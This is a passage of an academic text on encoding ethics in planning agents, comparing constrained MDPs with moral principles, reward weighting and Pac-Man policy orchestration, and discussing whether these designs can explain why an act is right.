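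Stating a moral requirement as a limit on a total makes planners less interchangeable. Ordinary value iteration can't enforce such a limit, because it chooses the best action in each state separately and the limit applies to the whole policy. The designer needs a planner that accepts a second input alongside the reward.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, generalise the idea from limits on costs to any *moral principle* ρ, a function that classifies each policy as moral or immoral. The system has an ordinary MDP for its task and a separate *ethical context*, which holds the information that the principle needs. It then solves

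$$\max_\pi V_\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi)$$

They implement simplified versions of three ethical theories. Under divine command theory, the agent may not take any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Under virtue ethics, the agent may only do what a moral exemplar did in the same state in a recorded demonstration. The third theory draws on Ross's *prima facie duties*, which can conflict with and outweigh one another.

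The ethical context for the third theory consists of a set of duties, a penalty $\phi(\delta,s)$ for neglecting duty δ in state $s$, and a tolerance τ. Let $\Delta_{s'}$ be the duties that the agent neglects in state $s'$. The expected total penalty from state $s$ is

$$J_\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\Big[\sum_{\delta\in\Delta_{s'}}\phi(\delta,s')+J_\pi(s')\Big]$$

and a policy is moral if the average of $J_\pi$ over the starting states is at most τ. Written in terms of occupancy measures, this is a linear constraint, so standard methods can solve the problem. (The linear version counts discounted visits, so neglecting a duty late in a journey counts for less than neglecting it early.)

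Svegliato and colleagues tested the three theories on a simulated car that has to cross a city. The car has a duty to drive smoothly, which it neglects by going slowly when there are few pedestrians. It also has a duty to drive carefully, which it neglects by speeding, or by driving at the speed limit when there are many pedestrians. They define the *price of morality* as the largest loss of value in any state, compared with a car under no moral principle. The table gives it as a percentage for three journeys:

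| Moral principle | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Never speed, or drive at the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Copy cautious drivers and those who avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

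The price falls as the tolerance rises. In the second journey it reaches 94.43%, because the exemplars' detours nearly double the cost of the trip. Copying cautious drivers, which represents virtue ethics, has exactly the same price as the second set of prohibitions, which represents divine command theory. The choice of states, exemplars and tolerances seems to matter more here than the choice of theory.

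In a small user study, seven planning and robotics experts tried to make the car obey a rule, both by writing duties with a tolerance and by editing the reward. Under the rule, the car could speed among few pedestrians, or drive at the limit among many, at most once per trip on average. It could never speed among many. When the experts wrote duties and a tolerance, all their policies obeyed the rule and were as fast as it allowed. When they edited the reward, most of their policies either broke the rule or were slower than necessary. Writing duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for editing rewards.

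The task did favour the duties, because "at most once on average" limits a total, and the best policy under such a limit can be a random mixture that no reward makes uniquely optimal. Some of the experts who edited rewards may have been looking for reward values that don't exist. Still, the rule is a realistic one, and the result suggests that people find it easier to state a limit than to work out the penalty that would enforce it.

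Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein go further in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* and claim that systems which mix task rewards with ethical rewards cannot give guarantees. This is too strong, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight on the ethical reward guarantees ethical behaviour when an ethical policy exists. But the designer must be able to calculate that weight, while a constraint gives a guarantee for any task reward.

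### What a constraint doesn't fix

A constraint can be impossible to satisfy. If the robot has promised two customers to be at their doors at noon, a limit of zero broken promises leaves no permitted policy. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications. If the requirement were in the reward instead, the robot would break one of the promises. The failure is inconvenient, but because of it the developer learns about the conflict before the robot acts.

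Moving a requirement into the planner doesn't improve its wording. The robot that left by the back door so the gardener couldn't ask it for a promise would do the same if the planner had a rule against entering the garden on days when the robot has made a promise.

A constraint may also fail to satisfy people who think that duties forbid certain acts whatever happens later. In the case of the three flower beds, the robot breaks one promise if it crosses Ada's bed and two if it doesn't. If the designer allows one breach in total, the constraint requires the robot to cross Ada's bed. To prevent this, the designer has to forbid that particular act and accept the two later breaches.

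Some moral principles also need much more information than a list of duties. Nashed and colleagues consider a car that is merging into another lane. A utilitarian principle might require it to minimise everyone's total driving time, so the car needs models of the other drivers and of how its own actions affect them. Another of their principles adapts John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The designer lists the facts to hide, such as which car is one's own. Whenever two situations are alike apart from those facts, the value of the car's policy must be within some tolerance of the other driver's value:

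$$|V_\pi(s)-V_i(s_i)|\le\tau$$

The other driver's values $V_i$ are inputs to this calculation. If another driver can expect 10, the car can get 15, and the tolerance is 2, the car can take at most 12, even if nobody gains from the reduction. A planner would enforce this limit exactly, though a philosopher might reject it as a reading of Rawls.

### Switching between two policies

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues took a different approach in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). They used Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can sometimes eat "scared" ghosts. A rule against eating ghosts stood in for ethics. Knoks and Slavkovik describe the system as having three parts.

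The first part learns a policy from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from games in which Pac-Man behaves as the designers want, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises those rewards. The second part learns a policy that maximises the game's own rewards, which were 10 for a dot, 500 for clearing all the dots, −500 for running into an unscared ghost and 200 for eating a scared one. The third part, the *orchestrator*, chooses which of the two policies to follow at each step.

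Since a scared ghost is worth as much as 20 dots, the second policy has a strong incentive to eat ghosts. Of the four weights learned from the demonstrations, the one for eating ghosts was the largest in magnitude, at −0.97059, so the system had inferred the rule against eating ghosts without anyone writing it down. The researchers could adjust a setting in the orchestrator to make Pac-Man avoid eating ghosts or score more points.

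That setting is the moral weight in another form, and someone still has to choose it. Switching also creates a problem that the other designs avoid, because each policy may be sensible on its own but nobody planned for the combination. Suppose the delivery robot has one policy that maximises deliveries and another learned from couriers who never enter the garden. If the delivery policy chooses the first step, the robot enters the garden. If the courier policy then takes over, it has to act in a place that none of its demonstrations covered.

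### Explaining why an act is right

Knoks and Slavkovik ask whether designs like these can explain an agent's verdicts. They use a familiar example in which you have promised to meet a friend for dinner but could save a drowning child instead. Saving the child is right *overall* because the reason to do it outweighs your promise. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it helps explain why you might feel that you owe your friend an apology. Philosophers call such reasons *contributory* and explain overall verdicts in terms of them.

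An optimal policy gives overall verdicts on what the agent should do. The reward should supply the contributory reasons, which count for or against an act, but a single number can represent only one way in which an act is good or bad. For example, smoking a cigarette is pleasant and unhealthy, and a reward of −2 records neither fact. Saying that an act maximised the reward is therefore a poor justification for it.

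A designer can partly answer this by keeping the components of the reward separate. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, each component has its own value, and the planner can report them all. With the original parcel and a penalty of 3, the robot could report that faster delivery counted 1.71 in favour of the garden and that damage to the garden counted 3 against it. The criticism therefore applies most clearly to designs that discard the components. The designs fare differently:

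| Where the moral requirement is | What could explain an act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One weighted reward | Separate totals for the task, norms and praiseworthy acts | The agent learns only from their sum |
| A hidden reward | What the agent asked and what it was told | The reasons behind the reward that it inferred |
| A constraint | The duty or limit that ruled out a better-paid act | Moral reasons for choosing between permitted acts |
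| A separate policy | Which policy chose the move | A clear line between moral and other aims |

Knoks and Slavkovik criticize the Pac-Man system most. The rewards behind its constrained policy combine success in the game with penalties for eating ghosts, so there is no separate moral reward for judging whether an action is right or wrong. They prefer the later work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which can represent several moral reasons because each value has its own reward. But if the values have a fixed order, one kind of reason always outweighs another. A robot that puts safety strictly above promises would save the drowning child, but it would also break any promise if that prevented a scraped knee. A weighted sum can treat these cases differently if the rewards reflect how bad each injury is.

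The words "right" and "wrong" fit constraints better than rewards, because a policy either satisfies a moral principle ρ or violates it. But ρ applies to whole policies, so it can rule out a policy that neglects duties too often without marking any single act as wrong.

Keeping the components separate doesn't answer all of Knoks and Slavkovik's criticism, because they also doubt that reasons are quantities to add up. If someone obtained a promise by lying, there may be no reason at all to keep it. Adding a value for the promise to a value for the lie would give the right result only if the two happened to cancel, so the designer would have to include in the state the conditions under which a promise counts. Knoks and Slavkovik present their test as one consideration among several, which seems fair, since a system that runs people over and gives excellent reasons for it is worse than one that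 stops and gives none.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that first infers its obligations from the reasons that apply in its situation. If it is obliged to achieve something, such as rescuing a person, it follows a policy learned through ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is obliged to respect a constraint, a filter removes actions that are too likely to violate it. Obligations to achieve something therefore go into a reward, while constraints restrict the planner, and the agent can trace both back to reasons. The designer still has to decide what probability of violation is acceptable.
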